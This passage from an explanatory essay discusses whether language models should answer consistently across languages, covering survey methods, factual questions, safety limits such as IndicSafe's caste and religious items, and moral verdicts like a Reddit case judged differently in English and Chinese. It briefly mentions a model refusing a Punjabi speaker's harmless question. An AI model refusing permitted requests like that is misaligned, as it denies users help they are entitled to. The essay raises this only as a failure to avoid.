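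Language is a crude guide to a population. The surveys used Spanish in Spain, Bolivia and Mexico, and Vicario and colleagues had to use essentially the same model answers for every country surveyed only in Spanish. Most of the Kenyan interviews were in English. English speakers include Kenyans, Australians and many others, so a model meant to match "the views of English speakers" would probably match those of whichever group has written the most.

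### Facts, safety limits and moral judgments

How closely a model's answers should agree across languages depends on the question. On matters of fact, such as which driver ran a red light, conflicting answers in two languages can't both be right. The model may have to admit uncertainty, but given the same evidence, it should be equally uncertain in both languages.

Limits on dangerous help should also be the same in every language, because instructions for poisoning someone do as much harm in Latvian as in English. But translating limits written in English isn't enough. *IndicSafe* includes caste insults and religious provocations that a team thinking only of American users might never have considered. A model needs local knowledge to apply the same limits everywhere, and to avoid refusing a Punjabi speaker's harmless question because it contains something unfamiliar.

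Moral judgments leave more room for difference, partly because people's expectations of each other may depend on where they live. A model can reasonably consider where the people in a story live and what they expect of each other, but the prompt language is only a rough guide to either. Someone in Texas, for example, may write in Spanish.

The Reddit narrator who objected to her house guests showering together got opposite verdicts in English and Chinese, although her family was the same in both cases. Either verdict might be defensible, but a better answer in both languages would say that it depends on what the household considers normal, and ask her what that is.
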